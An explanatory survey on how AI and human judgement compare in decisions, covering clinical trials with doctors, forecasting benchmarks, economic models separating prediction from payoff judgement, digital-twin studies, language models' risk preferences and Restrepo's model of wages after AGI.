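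The AI papers cost far less to write, but they may take more work to verify. An agent can analyse the same data in hundreds of ways until something looks significant by chance. Nic Fishman and Gabriel Sekeres calculate that ruling this out would take about 7,000 checks for an AI author, compared with 50 for a human. The Zurich project warns readers not to use its papers as evidence for policy.

### When a person adds to a machine's decision

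Many organisations hope to avoid choosing between people and machines by having them decide together. As the clinic example showed, in theory this can't make decisions worse if whoever combines the two judgements knows which to trust.

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, pooled 106 experiments that had tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks showed more promise. Most of the experiments predate today's language models.

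Two more recent comparisons are randomised trials with doctors. The first, by Goh and colleagues, gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Some used only their usual reference sources, and the others also had GPT-4. The second, *From Tool to Teammate*, tested a more structured method with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed.

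| | Usual resources only | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (median score) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate* (average accuracy) | 75% | 82% to 85% | 90% |

In the first trial, GPT-4 made no measurable difference to the doctors' performance. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives a confidence interval of −4 to 8 points for the improvement, so a modest benefit remains possible. Doctors with GPT-4 took slightly less time per case, 519 seconds against 565, but *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* notes that this difference was not statistically significant either. In the second trial, the AI clearly helped. Clinicians who gave their opinion before seeing the AI's averaged 82%, and those who saw the AI's first averaged 85%, but neither group did measurably better than the AI alone.

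A little arithmetic shows why adding a person to a strong machine is hard. Suppose the machine gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, and a doctor reviews every answer. The doctor overturns 8% of the right answers, which loses 72 cases, and corrects 22% of the wrong ones, which gains 22. The pair gets 850 right. In general, if the machine is right with probability p, the doctor overturns a share a of its right answers and corrects a share b of its wrong ones, the doctor helps only if

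(1 − p) · b > p · a.

To improve on the accuracy of a machine that is right 90% of the time, a doctor reviewing its answers must correct wrong ones at more than nine times the rate at which they change right ones to wrong. If the machine is right 60% of the time, the first rate need only be more than one and a half times the second. A doctor who improved the results of last year's machine can therefore worsen those of a more accurate machine this year without having become less skilled.

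A doctor might wrongly overrule the machine for several reasons. Goh and colleagues suggested that their participants wrote poor prompts, held on to their first diagnosis, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but their trial did not test these explanations. The opposite mistake is to accept bad advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors become more accurate with a model's help but also come to rely on it when it is wrong. This false reliance corresponds to a low b in the formula.

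The trials on written cases also leave out the best reason to involve a doctor, which is that the doctor may have information the machine lacks, such as something noticed at the bedside. Because everyone worked from the same text, these trials can measure how well doctors correct a machine's reasoning, but they provide little evidence of how much doctors could contribute by adding information.

*AI forecasting in 2026* describes an experiment with 991 people in which those with an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo forecast 24% to 28% more accurately than those without it. This shows that the assistant improved people's forecasts, but a firm deciding whether to keep its forecasters needs to know whether people forecast more accurately with the assistant than it does alone.

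The cost of doctors' time can also outweigh a small gain in accuracy. If reviewing 1,000 cases raises the number of right answers from 900 to 910, and each review takes ten minutes, the doctors spend about 17 hours per additional right answer. That time is justified if the mistake would have killed someone, but hard to justify if it concerns a rash. *The human-machine paradox* (Zanardelli, 2025) reports simulations that include such costs. In complex tasks, combining a person and a machine produced the most value when each improved the other's work. When they did not, the combination could do worse than either alone. These results come from a model with assumed costs, so they show what can happen but not how often it does.

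### Decisions that nobody has tested

All of these tests use questions that are settled within months, or work that an expert can grade immediately. Many important decisions fit neither description. ForecastBench includes questions with horizons of up to ten years, but those that have resolved so far are mostly short-term. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people still have the edge over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to check.

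Rare decisions are also hard to test because there are too few of them to score. Suppose one adviser makes a disastrous choice 5% of the time and another 10%. A researcher would need about 430 decisions from each to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. A government that decides whether to close schools in a pandemic once a decade would need more than 4,000 years to collect that many. Pooling a hundred governments would shorten this to about 43 years in theory, but the same pandemic reaches all of them at once, so their results are far from independent.

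Policy questions are also usually conditional. An official wants to know what will happen if schools close, which is harder to predict than whether they will close. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared in November 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there think the systems have improved but still trail top superforecasters. To test causal forecasts, the institute uses Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and observe both outcomes of a choice, which is impossible in the real world. It is not yet known whether skill in the game carries over to a real economy.

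Human and AI forecasters have both done poorly at predicting the progress of AI. In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters of both kinds gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists this among several underestimates. One possible explanation is that good forecasters start from how often something has happened before and adjust slightly, which fails when a field is changing quickly. Another is that they made one large mistake about the pace of AI that affected their answers to many related questions. If the first explanation is right, the method that wins forecasting tournaments may be least reliable in unprecedented situations, which include many of the highest-stakes decisions.

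Finally, every benchmark here supplies the question, so none measures opportunity judgement, the ability to notice that a question needs asking. Good Judgment reports that in its trial runs AI systems wrote forecasting questions that relied on data that did not exist, had ambiguous criteria for settling them, or missed the political context that would make the answer useful. This evidence is thin, because the company sells human forecasts and the trials were informal, but it fits the finding that AI-generated economics papers fall short mainly in their ideas.

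## Prediction and judgement as separate inputs to a decision

Even with perfect forecasts, a decision-maker has to judge what the outcomes are worth. Agrawal and colleagues base their account of AI on this division between prediction and judgement. They argue that recent advances in AI are all advances in prediction, meaning the use of known information to produce new information, such as turning a scan into the probability of a tumour. Prediction is therefore becoming cheap, and people will use more of it. But a bank that is unsure whether a card payment is honest needs to know both the probability of fraud and how bad it is to turn away an honest customer compared with paying a thief. Working out that comparison is payoff judgement, which Agrawal and colleagues assign to people.

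### A model in which thinking takes time

The city council in the earlier example agreed on its table of values before it compared any actions. Agrawal and colleagues drop the assumption that decision-makers already have such a table in their 2018 model. The decision-maker chooses between a safe action with a known payoff and a risky action whose payoff in each state is either high or low. Working out whether the payoff is high or low takes time and thought.

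Suppose a hospital can give a patient its usual treatment, worth 6 whatever the patient has, or a new one that is worth either 10 or 0. The patient has one of two equally likely conditions. For each condition there is an even chance, before anyone has thought about it, that the new treatment is worth 10. If thinking were instant, the hospital could expect the following:

- With neither a diagnosis nor payoff judgement, the new treatment averages 5, so the hospital gives the usual one and gets 6.
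- With a perfect diagnosis alone, the hospital knows the condition but not what the new treatment is worth for it. The average is still 5, so the hospital again gets 6.
- With payoff judgement alone, the hospital switches only if the new treatment is worth 10 in both conditions, which happens a quarter of the time. It gets 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7.
- With both, it switches whenever the new treatment is worth 10 in the patient's actual condition, which happens half the time, and gets 8.

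The diagnosis adds a value of 1 for a hospital that can value the results and nothing for a hospital that can't. Economists call two inputs complements when each raises the value of the other, and substitutes when each lowers it.

When thinking takes time, the result depends on how long. Let λ be the chance that one period of thought settles the payoff in one state, and δ the share of its value that a payoff keeps when it arrives a period later. On average a decision-maker who thinks before acting keeps a share

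q = λ / (1 − (1 − λ)δ)

of the final payoff. If the hospital has a 50% chance each week of settling the question and a week's delay costs 10% of the value, q is 0.5/0.55, or 0.91. The table gives the hospital's best expected result at different values of q.

| q | Without a diagnosis | With a perfect diagnosis | What the diagnosis adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 6.00 | 6.40 | 0.40 |
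| 0.90 | 6.08 | 7.20 | 1.12 |
| 0.94 | 6.35 | 7.52 | 1.17 |
| 1.00 | 7.00 | 8.00 | 1.00 |

When payoff judgement is below 0.75, thinking is so slow that the hospital gives the usual treatment at once even if it knows the condition. From 0.75 to about 0.94, better judgement makes the diagnosis more valuable. Above that, better judgement makes the diagnosis less valuable, because a hospital without one finds it worthwhile to think about the second condition whenever the new treatment turns out well in the first. Quicker thinking then helps it with both conditions, while a hospital with a diagnosis has only one to think about.

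Agrawal and colleagues prove more generally that prediction and payoff judgement are complements until thinking is easy enough to apply to both states, and substitutes after that. They still regard complementarity as the more natural case. With many possible states, few actions are good in all of them, so a person without a prediction usually falls back on a default. Each additional state that a machine can identify gives the person another case where thinking can improve the decision.

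Whether better prediction makes judgement more valuable also depends on whether the judgement reveals benefits or drawbacks. A companion paper, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018), considers a decision-maker who may notice a hidden benefit or a hidden drawback of the risky action. Suppose that the new treatment is worth 10 in one condition and 0 in the other, and that a careful doctor may notice something that adds or subtracts 5 in the good condition. Without a diagnosis, the hospital leans towards the usual treatment. Noticing the benefit raises the new treatment's average value to 7.5 and changes the decision, while noticing the drawback does not change it. If a diagnosis shows that the patient has the good condition, the hospital leans towards the new treatment, which is worth 10. Noticing the benefit then does not affect the decision,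 but noticing the drawback cuts the value to 5, and the hospital chooses the usual treatment. Better prediction therefore makes skill at spotting drawbacks more valuable and skill at spotting hidden benefits less valuable, so even in this theory, improvements in AI do not always make human judgement more valuable.

### Opportunity judgement and payoff judgement

Steve Jobs called the computer a bicycle for the mind. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, turn his phrase into a model of someone who improves a piece of work step by step. At each step the person notices a possible improvement with probability γ, which measures opportunity judgement, and then works on it. The process stops the first time nothing comes to mind. If each improvement has a net value of M and delay costs nothing, the work is worth

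γM / (1 − γ).

A designer who has a 50% chance each time of noticing another improvement makes one improvement on average. At 80% the average is four, and at 90% it is nine. If software raises the net value of each improvement from 2 to 3, it adds 1 to the value of the first designer's work, 4 to the second's and 9 to the third's. In the model, software always adds more value for people with better opportunity judgement, which is the ability to notice possible improvements.

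That result depends on the software not changing γ. Suppose it also suggests improvements, raising every designer's γ to 90%. The designer who began at 50% goes from 2 to 27, a gain of 25, while the one who began at 90% goes from 18 to 27, a gain of 9. The software now helps the designer with the weakest opportunity judgement most, so it substitutes for that skill.

For payoff judgement, the 2025 paper uses the example of a doctor who diagnoses a patient and then treats the diagnosed condition. Let p be the accuracy of the diagnosis and α the probability that the doctor knows a treatment for that condition. Without one, the doctor does nothing and the payoff is 0. The expected payoff is

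α × [p × (value of a right treatment) + (1 − p) × (value of a wrong treatment)].

If a right treatment is worth 10 and a wrong one −4, a doctor who always knows the right treatment for a diagnosis averages 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 4 = 5.8 per case when 70% of diagnoses are right. When an AI tool raises that share to 95%, the average rises to 9.3.

| How often the doctor knows the treatment | Payoff at 70% accuracy | Payoff at 95% accuracy | Gain from the tool |
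|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 5.80 | 9.30 | 3.50 |
| 90% of the time | 5.22 | 8.37 | 3.15 |
| 40% of the time | 2.32 | 3.72 | 1.40 |

These figures hold the doctor's effort fixed. In the model, a doctor with a good tool puts in less effort, and in the general version that can leave the final accuracy lower than before. Suppose the doctors cut back enough that accuracy falls from 70% to 65%, and the time they save is worth 1 per case. The doctor who always knows the treatment loses 0.7 from the lower accuracy and gains 0.3 overall. The doctor who knows it 40% of the time loses only 0.28 and gains 0.72 overall, so the tool is worth less to the doctor with better payoff judgement. Agrawal and colleagues therefore claim that payoff judgement complements a tool only if the tool does not reduce effort so much that the results get worse.

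The medical example also shows that payoff judgement is ambiguous, because it can mean knowing which drug cures an infection or knowing how much a patient minds the drug's side effects. Which drug works is a matter of medical fact, and a machine can learn it from records as it learns to diagnose. In the primary-care comparison described earlier, Claude Opus already scored well above physicians on the choice of first treatment. The reason for expecting people to keep payoff judgement applies far better to judging how much the patient minds the side effects than to choosing the drug that cures the infection.

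Few experiments separate prediction from judgement. In one, Roldán-Monés of Esade Business School randomly gave participants in a university debating competition access to generative AI. According to Agrawal and colleagues, it made the stronger debaters 12% more likely to win and changed little for the weaker ones. The weaker debaters' arguments became clearer, while the stronger debaters improved in credibility and rebuttal. In a call centre, by contrast, AI raised the productivity of novices by 34% and barely helped experienced staff. Agrawal and colleagues infer that AI amplified judgement in the debates and replaced prediction in the call centre. The results fit the theory, but the debate experiment did not measure judgement separately from skill at carrying out the task, so other explanations are possible.

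A third study, a paper by Toner-Rodgers about AI in materials research, should not count. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) stated that the university had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and wanted the paper withdrawn. The International Monetary Fund article that reports the other two results, published in June 2025, originally relied on this paper as well. The IMF's magazine removed its references to the paper two weeks after publication.

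### Whether better tools make full automation less likely

Agrawal and colleagues conclude from the 2025 model that firms may automate less as tools for people improve. They assume that full automation requires somebody to fix the machine's judgement in advance, in rules or training data. A designer can see halfway through a project that it needs rethinking, but a fully automated system must proceed on the judgement built into it. Better tools make each use of the designer's judgement more productive, which makes that flexibility more valuable.

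In an invented example, a designer keeps working for as long as she notices another possible improvement, which happens 80% of the time, so she makes four attempts on average. Each attempt succeeds 70% of the time, and she recognises the value of a success 90% of the time. A recognised success is worth 10, and an attempt costs 2. Each attempt is therefore worth 0.7 × 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 4.3 on average, and the whole project 17.2. An automated system succeeds equally often and costs only 0.1 per attempt, but its opportunity judgement (noticing improvements) and payoff judgement (recognising their value) are each 90% as good as hers. It makes 2.57 attempts worth 5.57 each, or 14.3 in total. If a better tool raises the designer's success rate to 80% and halves her costs, her total rises to 24.8 and her lead over the system grows from 2.9 to 10.5.

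The same technology would probably improve the automated system too. If its success rate rose to 95%, its total would be 19.5, still lower than hers. But if its judgement also rose from 90% to 95% of hers, its total would be 25.4 and it would overtake her. The claim that better tools discourage automation therefore depends on machine judgement staying the same while everything else improves.

In support, Agrawal and colleagues note that cash machines led to more people working in retail banking, and that AT&T took nearly a century to fully automate its telephone switching. Firms did automate some routine decisions early, such as detecting card fraud, where the judgement required was small and stable. These cases show that automating part of a job often raises the value of the rest. But cash machines and telephone switches followed fixed rules, whereas an agent based on a language model chooses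 its next step based on what it has just found and can stop to ask the client a question. The main dispute is whether this counts as judgement fixed in advance, and the model assumes an answer.

### The argument that values are the person's own

In the 2018 model, only people exercise payoff judgement. Agrawal and colleagues justified this assumption by noting that AI had no way at the time to work out the values people hold. That is a claim about technology, and it may stop being true. A stronger claim is that no machine could ever exceed people in payoff judgement, however good the technology. It rests on four premises:

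1. Whether an action is right for someone depends on what its outcomes are worth.
2. A person's own values determine what outcomes are worth to that person.
3. A machine's valuation is therefore correct only so far as it agrees with the person's.
4. Nobody can agree with a person's values more closely than that person does.

It follows that a machine can match people in payoff judgement but never exceed them. For private choices, the first three premises are hard to deny. The conclusion depends mostly on the fourth, which equates having values with knowing them.

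**People misjudge what they will value.** Suppose a violinist must choose between an operation that may leave one hand stiff and a drug that will make her tired every afternoon. She knows how much she loves playing, but not how much she would mind a stiff hand a year from now, because she has never had one. Her answer is a forecast, and a machine with reports from thousands of former patients might make a better one. Her later feelings matter because she is choosing a life she will lead later. A defender of the argument can reply that only the values she holds today count, but having followed those values won't help her if she comes to regret the choice.

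People also answer the same question differently at different times. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes a dataset on more than 2,000 people in which a language model predicted their answers with 71.7% accuracy, about 87.7% of the rate at which the same people repeated their answers when asked again. That implies they repeated their answers roughly 82% of the time. Some of the inconsistency may reflect a real change of mind, and some is probably noise. A machine that filtered out the noise could report a person's settled view more accurately than the person's latest answer does.

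**Public decisions involve many people's values.** The ownership argument assumes that there is one person whose values set the standard. A city council deciding on school closures has no such person. Suppose residents fall into three equal groups, and in a severe outbreak they value the options as follows:

| Group | Schools open | Schools closed |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 10 | 4 |
| Second third | 6 | 5 |
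| Last third | 0 | 9 |
| Average | 5.3 | 6 |

Two thirds of residents prefer open schools, so a vote keeps them open. The average value is higher with the schools closed, because the remaining third cares so much more. That average assumes that one resident's 9 means the same as another's, which nobody can check directly. A councillor needs an estimate of what residents value and a rule for combining their values. The estimate is a prediction about other people, and councillors have no special access to what residents value. Choosing the rule is a judgement, because no survey could show whether the council should count residents or add up how strongly they care. Councillors gain no advantage on either from the ownership argument, although they may still have the right to choose the rule.

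Agrawal and colleagues suggest at the end of the 2018 companion paper that a machine may learn to predict what a person would approve. Whenever a person overrules a machine, the correction becomes data, and with enough corrections the machine may learn when that person would object. In their view, prediction would then start to replace judgement. The obstacles they list are that some decisions are too rare to learn from, privacy limits the data, and workers have reason to sabotage the training of their replacements.

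This objection alone does not refute the conclusion, because a perfect imitation would only match the person. Combined with the first objection it does, since a machine could learn to predict what the violinist would approve of after living with the result for a year, which she cannot know yet. The argument does establish that the person's values remain the standard, but whether the person is the most accurate judge of how to meet that standard is an empirical question.

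### How well machines predict what a particular person wants

The most direct evidence comes from "digital twins", language models instructed to answer as a specific person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins of people who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and economic preferences. They then asked the people and their twins new questions in 19 studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a news article or apply for a job.

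Accuracy here is 1 minus the average gap between the person's answer and the twin's, as a share of the scale's range. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 0.833. Correlation measures whether people whose twins give high answers to a question also give high answers themselves.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with the real person |
|---|---|---|
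| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The 500 answers added almost nothing to accuracy beyond what age, income, politics and similar facts gave, and the difference of 0.002 could easily be due to chance. Most of the accuracy came from knowing how people in general respond. A correlation of 0.20 means the twins' answers accounted for about 4% of the variation between people.

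Earlier results looked much better. Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed people at length, and their simulated versions reproduced the people's survey answers about 86% as well as the people reproduced their own. Peng and colleagues object that the interview transcripts are not public, so nobody can tell how closely the interviews overlapped with the test questions. They also note that Park and colleagues computed correlations across questions for each person, which can make a model look better than it is. If nearly everyone rates clean water 7 and nuisance phone calls 1, a model that gives those two answers for everybody will correlate almost perfectly with each person, even with no information about any of them. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly concludes about personality questionnaires that "low average error is not, by itself, evidence of individualized behavior".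 OpenAI's GPT-4 was the best exception, but only for some traits.

The twins did little better at predicting group averages. Their average answer differed from the human average by 0.352 standard deviations, and Peng and colleagues calculate that this is about as precise as asking ten people. A council that wanted to know how its residents felt about school closures would learn more from a short survey of 50 residents.

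These results count against using present-day twins to decide on someone's behalf. They are weaker evidence about what machines could do, because the twins were prompted with each person's earlier answers but not trained on that person's behaviour. Such training can improve prediction in some settings. The studies also tested what people say in surveys. Nobody had to live with a twin's decision, so the studies do not measure whether people would approve of one afterwards.

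### Whether language models have consistent preferences of their own

An instruction such as "invest my savings sensibly" doesn't specify the client's values, and a machine that can't predict them will still act on some values. Economists test whether choices reflect any stable values by looking for contradictions. If someone buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another, and later buys the second when the first is cheaper, no single set of preferences explains both purchases. An index of consistency has a maximum of 1, which means the choices contain no such contradictions.

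*Revealed Rationality* (2026) recounts how Chen and co-authors gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 budgeting tasks in 2023, covering risk, time, food and generosity to others. The model's average consistency index was above 0.997 in every area, higher than for people in comparable experiments. Each task involved only two goods, which leaves less room for choices to contradict one another. Later work found that telling a model to take on a role, such as biotechnology expert, made its choices substantially less consistent.

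In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios that differed in expected return and risk, and made them answer immediately with a single letter. The models' rankings were largely consistent. They almost never chose a portfolio with a lower return and higher risk than the alternative, and if they preferred A to B and B to C, they preferred A to C. But changing an option's position in the list could alter the value a model placed on it, and adding a clearly inferior third option could shift how strongly the model preferred one of the first two. When two portfolios were close in value, these effects could change the model's choice.

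Buchanan and Foster also estimated each model's attitude to risk. They score a portfolio as

μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation (a measure of risk) and β is the strength of the aversion to risk. One portfolio in their example prompt returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and the other returns 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. At β = 0.01 they score 3.75 and 6.56, so the chooser takes the second. At β = 0.03 they score 1.25 and −4.32, so the chooser takes the first. The switch comes at about 0.017. All twelve models were averse to risk, but by amounts that varied between developers, so a client's portfolio could depend on which company's model did the choosing. A bold investor and a nervous one who gave the same vague instruction to the same model would get the same portfolio, and it would suit at most one of them.

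Fine-tuning, or further training towards a specific goal, fixed part of this. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to a chosen level of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the target. A machine can therefore apply a client's values consistently once somebody has stated them as a number. Few people could state their own β, and the twin studies suggest that models are poor at inferring such values from a person's other answers.

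The models in this test did not reason before answering, and none was among the strongest available in late 2026, so the results may not apply to current systems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that such findings are "prompt-, model-, version-, and domain-sensitive".

### The case that machines will absorb judgement too

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, reject the division of labour in the 2025 model. They argue that as AI systems learn to plan, act and learn on their own, they "increasingly internalize the very judgment capacities these models reserve for humans". In their account, machines can take over any task that people can reduce to a metric, and AI keeps extending what people can measure. Experts speed this up by turning their experience into training data, which pays them individually but helps to train their replacements.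 Eventually agents may simulate situations that nobody has met and find good policies for them. On this view, the gap between human and automated judgement that Agrawal and colleagues treat as given will shrink as machines improve.

Yet Catalini and colleagues expect people to keep checking and underwriting what machines do, working in areas so new that no useful map exists, and settling conflicts between values that no formula captures, which they call "intent arbitration". Their dissent therefore covers opportunity judgement and the factual part of payoff judgement, such as which drug cures which infection. It does not extend to the choice between the residents' vote and the residents' average, which the ownership argument left to people. Their view is also a theoretical forecast. The tests described earlier, in which agents had to design their own experiments, give it some support, but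 even the best agent failed more often than it succeeded.

Other papers from 2026 disagree about whether judgement will become abundant or scarce, partly because they mean different things by it. Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, separates four activities that such claims tend to merge. When a bank considers a loan, a person or machine predicts whether the applicant will repay, evaluates the application against the bank's criteria, judges whether those criteria suit this case, and authorises the loan. Machines are lowering the cost of prediction and evaluation, but the cost of judgement and authorisation need not fall at the same rate. Machine evaluations may also be less informative than their number suggests. Hill cites a study in which nine leading language models, acting as judges, together provided about as much information as two independent votes. His paper is a conceptual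 response to a company's new product and offers no data of its own, but its distinctions help explain the disagreement.

Dani Rodrik, a Harvard economist, writes in an essay for Social Europe that he long took comfort in the idea that judgement, taste and values would remain human while AI did the analysis, but that his experience with his own chatbot changed his mind. When he asked it a question, it also told him what else he should be looking at, suggested a different way to frame the problem, and drew parallels with his other projects. He then asked it to advise the US president on an imagined shortage of home care workers in 2027. It produced a costed memo on grants, pay and visas, along with a political strategy he had not asked for. When he told it to ignore political realities, it proposed drafting young people into a National Care Corps and turning empty offices and shopping centres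 into "care districts".

This is one person's experience, without a comparison group or blind grading, and Rodrik says he would like to think he would have reached similar ideas eventually. He supplied the care crisis, so the memo does not show that a machine would have noticed the problem. The unrequested suggestions are stronger evidence, because the 2025 model counts suggesting what to look at next as opportunity judgement, which it assumes the tool does not improve. The essay does not describe the chatbot deciding whether conscripting the young is an acceptable way to care for the old, and Rodrik does not conclude that people should hand such questions to AI. He compares AI to performance-enhancing drugs, whose benefits come before their harm, and argues for deliberate limits on its use.

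## What people would earn and do if machines could do all work

If machines take over judgement as well, people could still have work and wages, because ability alone doesn't determine who gets paid for a task. Whether a machine can do a task, whether it does the task better than a person, and whether it is worth using are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. In the tests described earlier, an AI system could complete some freelance projects, though perhaps not for less than clients had paid. AI forecasters had no clear lead over the best people, but they are still worth using because they cost so much less.

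A machine can be better than a person at a task and still not be worth using for it if the machine could do more valuable work instead.

### Comparative advantage and wages

Suppose a town has machines that can draft contracts and, by controlling robots, visit frail people at home. They beat people at both:

| | Contracts per hour | Care visits per hour | Contracts given up per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
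| Machine | 20 | 4 | 5 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The town needs 20 visits today, and it has 10 hours of machine time and 10 hours of people's time. If the machines make the visits, they spend 5 hours on them and draft 100 contracts in the other 5, while the people draft 10, for a total of 110. If the people make the visits, the machines draft 200. The town gets 90 more contracts when people make the visits, even though they are slower, because they give up fewer contracts per visit than the machines do, which gives them a comparative advantage in visits. The economist David Ricardo used this reasoning in 1817 to explain why two countries gain from trade even if one is better at making everything.

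The same example shows that comparative advantage guarantees little about pay. If a contract sells for $3, a machine earns $60 an hour drafting, and each visit it makes costs $15 in lost contracts. Nobody will then pay a person more than $15 a visit, or $30 an hour. If better robots let a machine make 30 visits an hour while its drafting speed stays the same, a machine visit costs only $2, and the most the person can earn from visits falls by 87%, to $4 an hour. She still has a comparative advantage in visits, since each one takes her the time to draft half a contract and takes the machine the time to draft two thirds of one. She also still has a reason to make visits, since drafting would pay her only $3 an hour.

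Comparative advantage therefore decides which work people do, but it guarantees them only what they could make on their own, here $3 an hour, and only if they can still get the land, tools and energy to do so. It also depends on machine-hours being scarce. If the town had more than it could use, a machine-hour would be worth nothing, and so would an hour of any work a machine could do.

### Restrepo's model

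Restrepo works out where this reasoning leads when computers can do every kind of work and the supply of computing keeps growing. In Restrepo's model, people or computers can supply each kind of work:

amount of work done = hours of human work + compute used / α.

Here α is the number of units of compute needed to replicate one hour of a person doing that work. It is infinite for anything computers cannot yet do. By the definition given earlier, AGI arrives when α is finite for every kind of work. Compute is limited at any moment but grows without bound. Output depends on how much of each kind of work is done, and doubling all of these amounts doubles output.

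Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must expand if the economy is to keep growing, because otherwise its price would rise without limit. His possible examples include producing food and energy, science, logistics, policing and decision-making. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while everything else grows, and its price need not soar. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support, judicial work and perhaps the work of academic economists as examples.

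Machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work. If only people did some essential task, its output would stay fixed while the rest of the economy grew, and the shortage would make it worth using compute for it. This is consistent with Ricardo even though machines and people do not specialise completely, because a trading partner large enough to need more than the other side can supply makes both goods, and its costs set the price of each. If the town above wanted 1,000 visits and its people could make only 20, machines would make the other 980, and the cost of a machine visit would set the price of all 1,000.

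Once machines do some of every essential task, an hour of human work is worth the compute it frees for other uses. People and machines then add to a common pool, and output is

A × (machine compute + compute needed to replicate all human work),

where A is the output that one more unit of compute yields. (Any supplementary work that machines don't do adds a further term, which is also limited by the cost of automating it.) Before AGI, compute made human work more productive and human work made compute more productive, because each did things the other couldn't. Afterwards, extra compute adds output without needing more people.

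Suppose a unit of compute yields 5 cents of output. If replicating an hour of a worker's labor takes 1,000 units, the worker can earn up to $50 an hour, because an employer would buy the compute rather than pay more. People can therefore earn the most by doing whichever of their tasks takes the most compute per hour to replicate. A nurse could earn up to 50 cents an hour filing records, which takes 10 units, or up to $30 an hour calming frightened patients, which takes 600.

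Supplementary workers' pay has the same ceiling and is usually below it. If replicating an hour of a waiter's work takes 400 units, or $20, restaurants that can hire waiters at $14 will not use machines. If waiters became scarce and their wage rose to $20, machines would start to compete with them. A job can therefore pay poorly even if nobody has automated it.

Labour's share of income follows from the same sum:

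| | Machine compute | Human work, in units of compute | Output | Paid to workers | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 900,000 | 100,000 | $50,000 | $5,000 | 10% |
| After machine compute grows tenfold | 9,000,000 | 100,000 | $455,000 | $5,000 | 1.1% |

Workers earn as much as before, but nearly all the growth goes to the owners of compute. In the second case, output would fall by about 1% if everybody stopped working, which is what Restrepo means by his title, *We Won't be Missed*.

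His own figures suggest how far off that might be. He estimates that all computers together can perform 10^21 operations a second today, and possibly 10^54 in the long run. He puts a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18. At the lower figure, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10^25 operations a second, 80,000 times the capacity of today's computers. That capacity would have to double more than 16 times to match them. But machines may be able to do useful work with far less computation than copying a brain would take, as pocket calculators already do with arithmetic, so they could catch up much sooner.

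The ceiling on wages can also rise. If machines do science in Restrepo's model, technology's growth rate equals compute's growth rate divided by β, which measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The value of a unit of compute rises with technology. If compute grows by 20% a year and β is 2, technology grows by 10% a year in the long run and output by 30%. The $50 ceiling would reach about $130 in ten years. Workers keep getting richer, although labour's share of income still falls towards zero.

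### What the model implies for people who decide

Restrepo's lists of bottleneck and supplementary work are only illustrations, and he thinks the boundary between them will depend on future preferences and problems. If decision-making is a bottleneck, machines will eventually make a growing number of decisions, because a bigger economy has more loans to approve, shipments to route and patients to treat. People could still make decisions too, but they would earn only what the compute they save would cost. If judges' work is supplementary, they might keep all of it, though their wages would be capped in a similar way.

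The classification depends on how much of each kind of work the economy needs, not on how good the decisions are. A court could keep human judges even if machines would rule more fairly, because the compute would earn more elsewhere. A bank could hand its lending to machines even if its staff decided equally well, because it could not hire enough people. It is also hard to tell which class some work belongs to. Judicial work, for example, would become a bottleneck if disputes multiplied along with contracts, because a fixed number of judges would hold up trade.

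Some decisions, such as whether a city should close its schools during an outbreak, fit neither description. A city makes this decision once per outbreak, however rich it becomes, and the computing needed would cost it very little. If people keep making the decision themselves, it will have to be for some reason other than the price of computing.

### Whether workers gain

Restrepo argues that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as in an economy without it. Suppose a group of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as before. If wages outside were lower than the old wage, this move would raise total output. A competitive economy would already have made any such improvement, so total wages can't have fallen below the old level. The guarantee covers only the total, so a nurse may gain while a clerk loses. Restrepo also notes that the argument fails if people need other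 scarce resources to work, because the zone would have to compete with the machines for them.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, point out that Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no automation, whereas today's workers already benefit from machines that do part of the work. They doubt that going from partial to full automation would help workers in the same way. They also note that wages have historically fallen when automation took over the most expert part of people's jobs.

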